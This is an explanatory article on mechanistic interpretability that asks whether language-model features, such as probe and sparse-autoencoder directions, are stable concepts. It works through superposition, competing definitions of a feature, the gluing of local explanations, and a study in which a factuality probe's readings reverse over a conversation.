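# Are language-model features stable concepts? What a feature-consistency test would need to show

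## What is a feature, and what would make it a stable concept?

A feature is a candidate unit for describing what a language model computes. It is usually a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and researchers name it after a human concept such as "in French", "factual" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Features are the basic vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

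Researchers use features to monitor models and change their behavior. Both uses assume that a feature named after a concept still represents that concept on inputs nobody has examined. A feature might pick out one well-defined property across everything the model processes, or its name might be accurate only for inputs similar to the examples the name was based on.

### Reading and writing along a direction

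A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Just as two numbers give a point on a plane, a list of several thousand numbers gives a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. All the possible activations at a layer make up its activation space.

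The idea that directions in such a space carry meaning is older than today's models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the lists of numbers an earlier kind of network assigned to words, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) say this finding probably helped make linear representations prominent.

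To read a concept along a direction, one takes the dot product of the activation and the direction, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose an activation space has only two dimensions and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "in French". A text with the activation (3, 1) gets the reading 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A text with the activation (−1, 1) gets −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. With a threshold of 1, the first text counts as French and the second does not.

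A probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. The researcher collects activations for French and non-French texts and fits the weights and threshold that best separate them. High accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two claims. Accuracy also depends heavily on how the researcher frames the concept. Linear probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished white discs from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers trained the probes to distinguish "my" discs from "your" discs instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

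Steering tests whether the network uses a direction. The researcher adds a vector to the activations during a run and observes the output. In the best-known case, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet and fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then said it was the bridge, as Beckmann and Queloz recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the size of the steering vector for magnitudes between −1 and 1, and that the effect tapered off beyond that range.

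### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like these. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe activations in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction. An activation x is then a weighted sum:

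x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that some features are directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. The strong version is false for at least some models. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction represents the day. The weak version is hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a defender can always say that the failed case was not among the "some". Yet practical methods depend on the hypothesis being true for the particular features they target. For example, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering offers direct control over a feature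 if a single direction encodes it.

The sum above does not limit the number of features to the number of dimensions. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the condition is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. We can add two directions to the small example, (0.8, −0.6) for "a question" and (1, 0) for "about cooking". An English recipe whose only active feature is cooking, with strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). Its dot product with the French direction is 1.2, which passes the threshold of 1 although the text contains no French. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes this false positive and still detects the French text, which scores 2.6. Interference is easier to limit in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It also does less harm when features are sparse,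 meaning absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed this effect by training small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five features were frequently present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is valid or merely useful. The hypothesis would explain why an individual neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation, often responds to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responded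 to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A probe needs a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large supply of activations, from which it learns a list of directions, its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and obtained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Their SAE rebuilds an activation x as

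x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a dictionary direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which entry i is active. The SAE computes each strength in a single step:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

This is a dot product with a learned vector eᵢ, plus a learned constant cᵢ, with negative results set to zero. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible on average, with x̂ as the rebuilt activation:

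‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with any activity, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ.

The penalty can determine which features an SAE uses to describe an activation. Take the recipe at (2, 0) again, with the offset at zero. An SAE with all three directions in its dictionary can rebuild it exactly as 2 × (1, 0), which is "about cooking" at strength 2, or as 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6), which is a question in French. Both descriptions fit the activation equally well, but the total activity is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second, so the penalty favours the first. An SAE with room for only two directions might never have learned the cooking direction, and would then have described the recipe differently.

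SAEs also have practical limits. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. An SAE's entries also depend on the text it was trained on. SAEs trained on general pretraining data lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data had them.

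### Competing definitions

Many researchers now call the entries of a dictionary "latents" and keep the word "feature" for whatever the latents are meant to capture. Others use "feature" for the entry itself. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts that technical sense and treats how such features relate to human concepts as an open question. Sharkey and colleagues found no satisfying formal definition in the field. The informal definitions in use are not equivalent.

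Elhage and colleagues found problems with two simple definitions of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model has learned that chemists don't yet understand. Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The definition doesn't specify how large the network must be or what data it should be trained on. It also offers no way to find the feature in the model being studied, where features may share neurons.

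Bricken and colleagues later gave a reason to doubt that size alone would lead a network to give each feature its own neuron. They imagined a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so the mixed neuron predicts better even though superposition plays no part. Because the example has a single neuron, it does not refute a definition about very large networks, but it weakens the presumption that training favors neurons that respond to a single feature.

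A second definition, borrowed from software, treats a feature as a primitive of the algorithm that the network runs, like a variable in a program. This definition fits small models with a known task. For example, researchers have worked out that a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. The definition doesn't settle whether a general language model has one algorithm to recover, since different programs can compute the same outputs. A network that sorts coloured shapes, for instance, might use a few properties or a longer list of object types.

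In practice, many researchers use "feature" more loosely to mean a salient property of the input that the network represents so that changing the representation changes behaviour sensibly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fits this definition. The definition doesn't specify which inputs the change has to work on, how strong the intervention should be, or who has to find the property salient. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) add two complications in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They cite several reports in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for producing it. They also expect some features to concern intermediate steps or planned outputs (such as "open mouth" in an animal), which a researcher who searches only for properties of the input would misdescribe.

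Under the remaining, geometric definition, a feature is a direction, a subspace or a region of activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the objects called features, each with its own assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable. The geometric definition makes features easy to compute with, but it does not determine which of the infinitely many directions should count as features, where the edges of a region lie, or how many dimensions a feature should have. Some features need more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays, which needs a two-dimensional subspace.

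Even the term "direction" is ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that a steering vector and a probe's weights are mathematically different objects, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose we double the first number in every activation and adjust the next layer so that the network's outputs stay the same. A steering vector (1, 1) must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe with the same weights, (1, 1), must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. A researcher must therefore choose a way to measure lengths and angles before claiming that a probe and a steering vector have "the same direction".

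### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is confusing partly because it covers two things. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of the network that does the encoding, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it stands for outside the network, such as a curve, a bridge or the French language. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the same distinction because it separates the question of what the network represents from the question of which parts of it do the representing. The geometric definition of a feature is about vehicles, while the definition by a dedicated neuron is mostly about contents, since it describes a property of the input and leaves largely open where a given model encodes it.

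A model can represent the same content with more than one direction. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that takes information from each token, multiplies it by a matrix A, and adds the result to the next token. If v marks toxic language in the current token, then Av marks toxic language in the previous one. Both directions represent toxicity, and Wattenberg and Viégas call them echoes. A probe trained on many tokens may find the sum of the two, while a probe trained only on the last token of each text may find Av alone. Their example is hypothetical, but they see something like it in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which has separate entries for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general entry for English prepositions.

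The opposite case, in which the vehicle stays fixed while the content shifts, is more worrying for anyone who relies on labels. Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic's researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature for sensitivity (it activates when the bridge comes up, in several languages and in images) and for specificity (it reaches its strongest activations only when the bridge is present). *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature activates, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both can be true, because the specificity test concerned the strongest activations, and weak activations are far more common. The direction is the same at every activation strength, but the label fits only the strong activations.

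Steering only partly closes this gap. Beckmann and Queloz draw on philosophical work in which correlation is not enough for representation. The feature must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour towards the thing it represents, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains success at the task. The bridge experiment is good evidence of a causal role. It is weaker evidence of what the feature represents in ordinary use, because setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the network in a state that it does not reach by itself.

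### Four kinds of stability

Whether a feature is stable depends on what the researcher varies, and there are four things to vary.

Contextual stability is stability across different inputs, and so across different regions of activation space, within one model. Lee and colleagues give a definition that makes this precise. A property is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given collection of inputs, if some weights W and offset b keep the average error of the readout Wx + b below a stated tolerance. Because the definition applies to one collection of inputs, one probe may succeed on recipes and another on legal texts without any single probe succeeding on both. Contextual stability requires that single probe or some principled link between the two. Older results show that performance can depend heavily on the collection. GloVe-type word vectors scored 75% on one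 set of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger set. Nor does a shared label ensure that studies examine the same thing. One study of "gender" examined the step from "king" to "queen", and another examined bias in sentences about nurses.

A test of search stability repeats the search on the same model and data. An SAE's training starts from random numbers, so a second run may produce a different dictionary. The features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as their order in the list. Every successful search should then return the same features.

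Cross-model stability means that separately trained networks have the same features. The coordinates of two networks have no natural correspondence, so features have to be compared by their contents or by fitting a map from one activation space to the other. Elhage and colleagues treat the reliable reappearance of features across models as one sign that features are more than arbitrary functions. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are composed of features, but interpret their cross-model comparisons as a sign that features exist in some sense beyond the individual model.

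Descriptive stability concerns the formal description, which consists of the coordinates, similarity measure, dictionary size, sparsity penalty and other choices made before the search. Yao and colleagues set a minimum requirement that a claim about a feature stay the same under any rewriting of the network's parameters that leaves its outputs unchanged. A claim that changes under such a rewriting is about the parameters, not the function the model computes. Changing the dictionary size is not a rewriting of this kind, so requiring features to survive it is a stronger demand.

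A feature can have some of these properties without the others. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Apart from ties, it returns the same answer on every run, so its search stability is perfect. But doubling one coordinate can change which direction it finds, and rerunning the analysis on the original activations would not reveal this. Repeated searches can therefore agree well on a feature that depends on the choice of units, or that represents no concept at all.

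Each definition of a feature leans on some of these properties more than on others.

| Definition of a feature | Stability it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron | Cross-model | "Reliably" is a claim about many networks, trained separately |
| Primitive of the network's algorithm | Descriptive and contextual | A program's variable keeps its role wherever the program uses it and whatever notation describes it |
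| Salient property open to manipulation | Contextual | Reading and steering have to work beyond the inputs that suggested the name |
| Direction, subspace or region | Search; also contextual if the claim covers the whole space | The same data should return the same geometry, and a fit in one region does not vouch for the next |

The dedicated-neuron definition does not require the vehicle to be contextually stable in any one model, since it allows a small network to carry a property in several scattered ways. The geometric definition does require this if one direction is supposed to serve the whole space. For example, a model might carry "in French" along one direction in recipes and along another in legal texts. These are two features if we identify a feature with its direction, but they may still be one if we identify it with its content, provided that both directions give the same result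 on texts where both apply.

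## When do local features add up to one global concept?

A few texts, such as allergy warnings on packaged food, could show whether the "in French" directions from recipes and legal texts agree where both apply. But covering a whole activation space may take hundreds of regions, and most pairs of regions share no activations. A researcher then has to infer one global feature from many local agreements between neighbouring regions, and this inference can be wrong even when every comparison finds agreement.

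### Comparing features on overlaps

A test of local consistency has four steps.

1. Cover the part of activation space that matters with regions, and let neighbouring regions overlap.
2. Fit a feature in each region, for example by training a probe on labelled activations from that region alone.
3. Compare each pair of features on the activations that their regions share.
4. Look for one global feature that restricts to all the local ones. Restricting a feature to a region means keeping its readings there and ignoring the rest.

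In the third step, the researcher can compare either readings or directions, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose every activation in an overlap has the form (a, 0). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give the reading a there, although their directions are 45 degrees apart. At (1, 3), outside the overlap, their readings are 1 and 4. Perfect agreement on a narrow overlap is therefore weak evidence that the probes agree elsewhere.

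The fourth step raises two questions, which Paul Wang (2026) asks about explanations of neural networks in the talk *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*. The first, called gluing, is whether a global description exists that restricts to all the local descriptions when they agree on their overlaps. The second, called separation, is whether that global description is unique, meaning that any two global descriptions that agree in every region are the same. If both answers are always yes, the descriptions form what mathematicians call a sheaf. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, by Grant and a different Wang, applies sheaf theory in experiments on language-model activations from paraphrased sentences.

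Local features are easy to combine into one global feature if a feature can be any rule that assigns a number to each activation and the local features agree exactly wherever their regions overlap. The global rule gives each activation the value assigned by any region that contains it. This may not work if the global feature must be something more specific, such as a single direction, or if the local features agree only approximately. For example, suppose activations lie on a line, and one local feature has the value x where x is zero or more, while another has the value −x where x is zero or less. They agree at zero, the only point their regions share, so they combine into a valid global rule, the absolute value of x, but no single direction produces that rule.

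### Illustration: a direction that drifts

In an invented example, ten regions lie in a row, each overlapping the next, and the fitted direction turns by 10 degrees from one region to the next. The similarity of two directions is measured by their cosine, the dot product of the directions when each has length 1, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Every pair of neighbours has a cosine of 0.985, which would pass almost any threshold. But after nine turns the direction has moved by 90 degrees, so the tenth direction is perpendicular to the first.

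| Region | Angle from the first direction | Cosine with the first direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10° | 0.985 |
| 4 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 7 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90° | 0.00 |

If the first direction is (1, 0), the tenth is (0, 1). An activation of (0, 3) in the tenth region has a reading of 3 along the local direction and 0 along the first, so a monitor built in the first region would miss the concept there.

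Whether one direction can serve all ten regions depends on the tolerance. The best compromise, at 45 degrees, has a cosine of 0.71 with the directions at both ends. If the researcher requires a cosine of at least 0.95, one direction is not enough, but three are, since each can cover up to four neighbouring regions. Changing the tolerance does not change the comparisons between neighbours.

Neighbour cosines also don't determine how far a direction has drifted. If each 10-degree turn went into a new dimension, perpendicular to all the earlier directions, the cosine with the first direction would be multiplied by about 0.985 at each step and would still be 0.87 after nine steps. The researcher has to compare distant regions directly to tell the two cases apart. A drift in direction may not mean that the concept has changed. The model might encode "in French" differently in each region, or the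 probes might have gradually switched from detecting "in French" to detecting "formal" because the two properties occurred together in the middle regions. Labelled texts that are French but informal, or formal but not French, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Illustration: a loop with no consistent sign

In another invented example, four regions overlap in a loop, A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. Each region has an axis, which is a line with no arrow, and the axes lie at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Adjacent axes are 45 degrees apart, so every adjacent pair has an absolute cosine of 0.71.

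A usable feature needs an arrow, because the sign separates "factual" from "not factual". If the arrow in A points to 0 degrees, matching each arrow to the one before it gives 45, 90 and 135 degrees in B, C and D. But D also borders A, and the cosine between their arrows is −0.71. Reversing D's arrow makes its cosine with A positive but its cosine with C negative.

No other choice works either. Reversing an arrow changes the sign of exactly two of the four cosines, so the sign of their product never changes. The product is negative for the choice above, so it is negative for all sixteen choices, and at least one pair always disagrees. If the researcher had not examined the overlap between D and A, the other three comparisons would have shown no problem. A test that follows a chain of neighbours can miss this kind of failure unless it also compares the last one with the first.

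*Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) defines a measurement of this kind for trained networks. The method changes an input in small steps until it returns to its starting point, and at each step estimates the rotation that best maps the network's features to their new positions. Multiplying these rotations gives the net rotation around the loop, called its holonomy. If the representation were linear throughout, the net rotation would be zero. Carrying an arrow around the invented loop in 45-degree steps would give a net rotation of 180 degrees, leaving the arrow pointing the opposite way.

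### Wang's conditions for an explanation

The two illustrations compare directions, but the theory in Wang's draft paper, *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems* (2026), covers any simplified account of a system, with a probe as the simplest case. It applies to systems that take an input, produce an output and may change their internal state. The researcher first chooses a "judge", which consists of two translations that sort raw inputs and outputs, respectively, into categories a person understands. An explanation is another system that works entirely in the judge's categories.

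Translating the input and then running the explanation must give the same result as running the real system and then translating its output. Suppose the judge translates texts and next words into the labels "French" and "other", and the explanation is that the next word is in the language of the text. The judge translates a French recipe as "French", so the explanation predicts "French". The model continues the recipe with "fromage", which the judge also translates as "French", so the results agree. If the model continued an English menu with "fromage", the explanation would predict "other" but the judge would translate the model's word as "French", and the explanation would fail in any region that contained the menu.

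For a system with internal states, the condition also covers the state that follows. Suppose the real system, given input i in state s, outputs o and moves to state t. The explanation E must satisfy

E(before(s), J(i)) = (after(t), K(o))

J and K are the judge's translations of inputs and outputs, and "before" and "after" translate the system's states into the explanation's states. Wang allows "before" and "after" to differ.

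Wang proves that separation holds if two explanations count as the same whenever they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. If two global explanations differ, they must differ for some combination of state and input. The regions cover every combination, so a researcher who checks all of them will find the difference in at least one. The proof doesn't apply if the regions miss some combinations, and in practice researchers have only a sample of the activations in each region.

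The answers change with the standard of sameness.

| When two explanations count as the same | Do the local parts determine the whole? | Do compatible parts always glue? |
|---|---|---|
| They match in every internal detail | Yes | Yes |
| They share an internal core | No | Yes |
| They give the same outputs for every input sequence | Yes | No |
| They give the same outputs for inputs that the judge can produce | Not in general | Not in general |

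### Why compatible explanations can fail to glue

In a second talk, *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems*, Wang (2026) works through a machine with four states, numbered 0 to 3, and two buttons, a and b. State 0 always outputs 0, and the other states always output 1. In states 0 and 3, button a leaves the machine where it is and button b moves it to state 2. The judge treats the two buttons as the same input.

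One region contains states 0, 1 and 2, and the other contains states 1, 2 and 3. The first region's local explanation predicts 0 forever when starting from state 0, and 1 forever when starting from state 1 or 2. The second region's explanation predicts 1 forever from any of its states. The two explanations are compatible because they make the same predictions from the shared states, 1 and 2.

No global explanation can combine the two local explanations. Because the judge merges the buttons, the explanation can have only one next state after state 0, although the machine may stay in state 0 or go to state 2. The translations after(0) and after(2) must therefore be the same explanatory state, p. The same reasoning applied to state 3 shows that after(3) must also be p. But p would have to output 0 forever to match the first local explanation and 1 forever to match the second. The comparison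 on the overlap missed this conflict because it covered only predictions that start from states 1 and 2, and the conflict arises when the machine enters state 2 from outside the overlap.

This counterexample relies on a permissive definition. If someone presses b in state 0 and then either button, the real machine outputs 0 and then 1, so the prediction of 0 forever is wrong at the second step. The definition allows this prediction because "before" and "after" can translate state 2 differently. If the two translations had to be the same, states 0 and 2 would need a common explanatory state despite their different outputs, and the first local explanation would not have qualified. Wang cautions that tweaks to the definitions change the results and that the final versions may differ.

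Another of Wang's examples connects gluing to complexity by showing that local explanations can be simple and correct even when every global one is as complicated as the original system. A toy sentiment classifier keeps a score from 0 to 3, which rises with positive words and falls with negative ones. The judge labels 0 and 1 "negative" and 2 and 3 "positive". Wang gives each half of the range a two-state explanation, and the two agree on the middle scores. A global explanation needs all four states because the current label alone doesn't determine the next one. A negative word changes the label if it lowers the score from 2 to 1, but not if it lowers the score from 3 to 2.

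For stateless explanations, which have no memory and include ordinary probes, Wang gives an exact condition for gluing in a continuous setting. The judge groups raw inputs into clusters that share a label. Gluing succeeds unless some cluster splits into separate pieces that neighbouring clusters do not reconnect. Consider the label "mentions a bank". If texts about rivers and texts about money form two separate regions of the input space, an explanation can predict words about water in one and words about finance in the other. These predictions never conflict because the regions do not overlap. But a global stateless explanation must attach one prediction to the label, and no single prediction is right for both regions.

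Given this result, researchers can look for a label whose examples fall into disconnected groups. But the theorem assumes continuous inputs, and texts are discrete, so researchers would have to apply it to activations and estimate from a finite sample whether a cluster is connected. Wang also notes that the results concern regions of data, and that splitting activation space itself into features needs different mathematical structures. The theorems therefore suggest what can go wrong with a dictionary of features but don't prove anything about one.

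### Approximate agreement

Real probes make errors, so Wang also considers explanations whose outputs may be off by up to a chosen tolerance. With this tolerance, each pair among three regions can share an explanation even when no single explanation fits all three.

Suppose the output has two dimensions, such as a score for "French" and a score for "formal". Three regions each contain one input, and the judge gives all three inputs the same label. The model's outputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), which form an equilateral triangle with side length 1. A stateless explanation must give one output for the label, and the tolerance is 0.55.

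Any two regions can share an explanation at the midpoint between their corners, which is 0.5 from each and so within the tolerance. No point is close enough to all three corners. The centre of the triangle, (0.5, 0.289), is 1/√3 (about 0.577) from each corner, which is too far, and any other point is farther from at least one of them. With a tolerance below 0.5, two regions can't share an explanation either, and with a tolerance of 1/√3 or more, all three can.

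Eduard Helly published the general rule as a theorem in 1923. If outputs have k dimensions, and every group of k + 1 regions has a common explanation within the tolerance, then all the regions together have one. For k = 1, this means checking pairs is enough. Each region allows an interval of outputs. If every two intervals overlap, the highest lower end cannot lie above the lowest upper end, so any point between those two ends lies in all the intervals. In two dimensions, checking pairs is not enough, as the triangle shows.

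| Output of the explanation | Regions to check at once |
|---|---|
| One of several fixed classes, with exact agreement | 2 |
| Probabilities for k classes | k |
| k unrestricted numbers | k + 1 |

Probabilities need one region fewer than unrestricted numbers because they add up to 1, so the last follows from the others.

The rule assumes that the explanation is stateless and that the allowed outputs form a closed convex set, which contains its boundary and the straight line between any two of its points. Wang uses ordinary straight-line distance. The tolerance limits the worst error in a region, but researchers usually report average accuracy, so a probe that is 95% accurate may not satisfy it. The theorem does not guarantee that the combined explanation is continuous, so its predictions may jump between similar inputs.

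A probe for one concept produces a single number, so comparing its readings in pairs is enough, provided that every pair of regions is compared and not just neighbours. With richer outputs, the number of groups to check grows quickly, and a hundred regions with five unrestricted scores would give more than a billion groups of six. A researcher who has all the outputs for a label can avoid these checks by finding the smallest ball that encloses the outputs and comparing its radius with the tolerance. The theorem matters more for audits in which separate teams have compared their probes two at a time and concluded that the whole set is consistent. Wang lists how often probes in real models agree in pairs but not as a whole set as an open question, and proposes experiments on transformers.

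### An atlas of local feature spaces

A geographical atlas covers the globe with flat maps, each accurate for one area, and readers match neighbouring maps along their borders. A single-author preprint from 2026 proposes describing language models in the same way, with many local feature spaces in place of one global dictionary. It names three obstructions to combining them:

- Local jamming occurs when a region has more active features than the number of directions that effectively matter for predicting the next token.
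- Shearing is a mismatch between two ways of translating features from one region to the next.
- Holonomy is the mismatch that remains after translation around a closed loop.

The experiments used about 200,000 activations from the middle of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on encyclopaedia articles, web text and code. The author sorted the activations into 128 clusters and used principal component analysis to find the 32 directions along which each cluster varied most. An activation was in the overlap between two clusters if their centres were the two nearest to it. On each overlap, the author fitted a rotation from one cluster's 32 coordinates to the other's and compared it with a rotation calculated from the angles between the two sets of directions, which served as a stand-in for the correct translation.

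The average shearing score was 0.20, where 0 is perfect agreement and unrelated rotations score about 0.71. The average loop score was 0.55, where an unrelated rotation would score about 1. Converting the scores to cosines makes them comparable. A shearing score of 0.20 means that the two translations of a direction have an average cosine of about 0.92. A loop score of 0.55 means that a direction has an average cosine of about 0.69 with itself after the round trip. Mismatches that look modest at each border therefore add up, as they do in the drift illustration.

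Part of the mismatch may come from poorly determined rotations. Removing the least reliable borders lowered the average loop score from 0.55 to 0.46, but it also reduced the number of independent loops from 84 to 17, and the remaining loops may not represent the whole space. Resampling the activations changed the scores little, which is evidence against pure sampling noise but not against a bias in the method. The average loop score was 0.69 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B, two other small models.

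The results on jamming were less consistent. In Llama, 35 of the 40 clusters examined had a provable positive lower limit on interference between features, and the measured interference never fell below it. The jamming index had a correlation of 0.63 with measured interference in Llama, but only 0.03 in Qwen and −0.08 in Gemma. The index is therefore not yet a general predictor of interference.

These measurements do not directly test concepts. The 32 directions in each cluster are those with the most variation, and nobody had matched them to properties such as "in French". The scores also depend on the stand-in for correct translation, as the preprint acknowledges, and on the assumption that linear maps are adequate. All the clusters lie in the same activation space, so they already share one set of coordinates. A large loop score shows that the fitted translations between local summaries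 are inconsistent with one another, but it doesn't rule out a global dictionary that some other method might find.

### What successful gluing establishes

When gluing succeeds, one global description matches the local ones for the chosen regions, judge and tolerance. This means more if the description is a single direction that accurately detects French text in every region than if it is a list of separate rules for separate regions. Even a feature that is zero on every activation glues perfectly, although it represents nothing.

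Wang's theorem on separation makes the global description's predictions unique, but different internal workings can produce the same predictions. One of Wang's examples is a system with a single state that always gives the same output. Explanations that cycle through three or six states reproduce that output exactly, so both pass the test, although the system has no cycle. Wang prefers to compare predictions because Wang thinks they are what matters for interpretability. That is reasonable for forecasting outputs, but a researcher who wants to edit the network needs to know which internal description is right.

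Like a single accurate probe, gluing local features together does not show that the model uses the resulting feature. Interventions can test this, but the researcher would have to change the feature in several regions, not just one, and check that the output changes in the same way in each.

Failing to combine local features into one doesn't prove that the concept is fragmented, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong kind of object. No single direction can replace the ten drifting directions well, but they all lie in one plane. A two-dimensional feature, like the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small, could contain them all if one rule for reading positions in the plane worked in every region.

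## Does a direction keep its meaning when the context changes?

The drifting direction and the inconsistent loop are invented examples, but a researcher can look for real changes by asking a model the same question before and after a conversation. They can then check whether a direction fitted before the conversation still gives the right reading afterwards. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for the concept "factual" in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* and found that the reading can reverse within a few exchanges.

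### A factuality probe over a conversation

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This balance of "Yes" and "No" answers keeps a probe from scoring well just by detecting one of the two words. The researchers also removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience.

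The researchers completed every question with each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression, a common type of linear probe, to 90% of the generic questions and kept 10% for testing. The probe gives each answer a score φ, which is positive if the probe classifies the answer as factual. To measure how well the scores separate right from wrong answers, the researchers added up the differences:

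margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the factual answers to two questions score 2 and 1 and the non-factual answers score −1 and −2, the margin is 3 + 3 = 6. If the factual and non-factual answers swap scores, the margin is −6. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers score higher on average. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the margin unchanged, so a uniform drop in scores cannot turn a positive margin negative.

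The researchers first trained the probe only on questions with no preceding text. They then tested it on held-out science questions, each preceded by a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two sample questions wrongly. The non-factual answers scored higher than the factual ones. A direction for "ethical", found in the same way, also reversed. Perhaps the probe had learned something like "the answer the model is supposed to give", which is normally the factual answer. The researchers therefore retrained it on a set that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, with labels that still followed the facts.

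They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One, from earlier published work, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The retrained probe still separated factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, but its margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly changed in a similar way.

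| Questions | No preceding text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Results for the identity questions were less stable than those for the general facts, perhaps because a conversation in which the model claims to be a god is partly about its identity. The chakras result is clearer than the one on machine consciousness, where the right answers are open to dispute.

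The reversal also occurred when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it does not depend on replaying another model's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect. One about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. When the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier responses, the margin rose substantially but did not fully recover.

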